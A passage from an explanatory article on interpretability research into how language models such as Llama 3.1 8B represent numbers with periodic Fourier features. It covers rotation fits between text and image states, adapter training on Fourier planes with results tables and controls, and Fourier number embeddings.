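| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

A random rotation failed with or without scaling, so the fitted rotation reflects a real correspondence. Changing 52 to 71 moves the hidden state similarly for text and images, but the directions differ and the distance is smaller for images. An unrestricted linear map does only about five points better, which suggests a rotation and a common scale capture most of the relationship.

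A power spectrum does not record directions, so it could not have revealed any of this. The fitted rotation shows that the causal geometry is largely shared, but not that the model performs such a rotation. The 91.4% result also comes from the 43rd of 48 layers, so the model may still take different steps to reach that state from a picture than from a line of text.

### Training a model towards ideal waves

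If Llama's base-10 circles help it count months, making them more regular should improve its answers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with offsets of up to 95 months. The original model answered only 36.3% of these questions correctly. It got every sum up to 12 right but did much worse on larger ones.

They trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights, without using the correct month as a target. The training signal came from eight Fourier planes at layer 18, one for the starting month and one for the offset at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. In each plane, training pushed the average hidden state of each number towards its ideal place on the circle and controlled how widely individual states spread around that average. Training used only sums up to 24.

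| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on sums up to 96 (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.3 |
| Trained on the correct months | 71.9 |
| Trained on the Fourier planes | 73.3 |
| Trained the same way on random planes | 28.4 |
| Trained on the Fourier planes with shuffled targets | 10.2 |
| Unchanged, with the improved planes copied in | 37.3 |

The two controls show that both the choice of planes and the position of each number on them matter. The close match between 71.9% and 73.3% is less reliable, because each is the best result from many configurations. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

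The last row is evidence that the more regular circles did not cause most of the improvement. Copying them into the original model raised accuracy by only one point, while copying the 16 directions that changed most during training recovered most of the improvement. Training on the Fourier planes must therefore have changed other parts of the hidden state that the model relies on more.

The null result might also be partly due to when the values were copied. According to Feucht and colleagues, the MLP in layer 18 combines the starting month with the offset, so values copied in after that MLP would come too late for it to use. Repeating the test with the values copied in just before the MLP would separate this explanation from the first.

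The experiment supports the claim that these planes are connected to the calculation, since random planes did not work as a training target. It is weaker evidence about how the original model uses them, because training can strengthen a weak connection or create a new one. The adapter in this experiment changed the weights of layer 4, well before the layer with the supervised planes.

The same difficulty arises when designers build the waves in from the start. *FoNE* (2025), by largely the same group that had studied GPT-2, gave each number a single token and set its embedding to cosines and sines with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, using two coordinates for each digit. Models with these embeddings learned arithmetic from much less data than models with ordinary number tokens. A network can evidently use waves well when they are its main source of information about a number. A model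 that learns its own embeddings can also use information about size, frequency and context, so it may rely on its waves much less.
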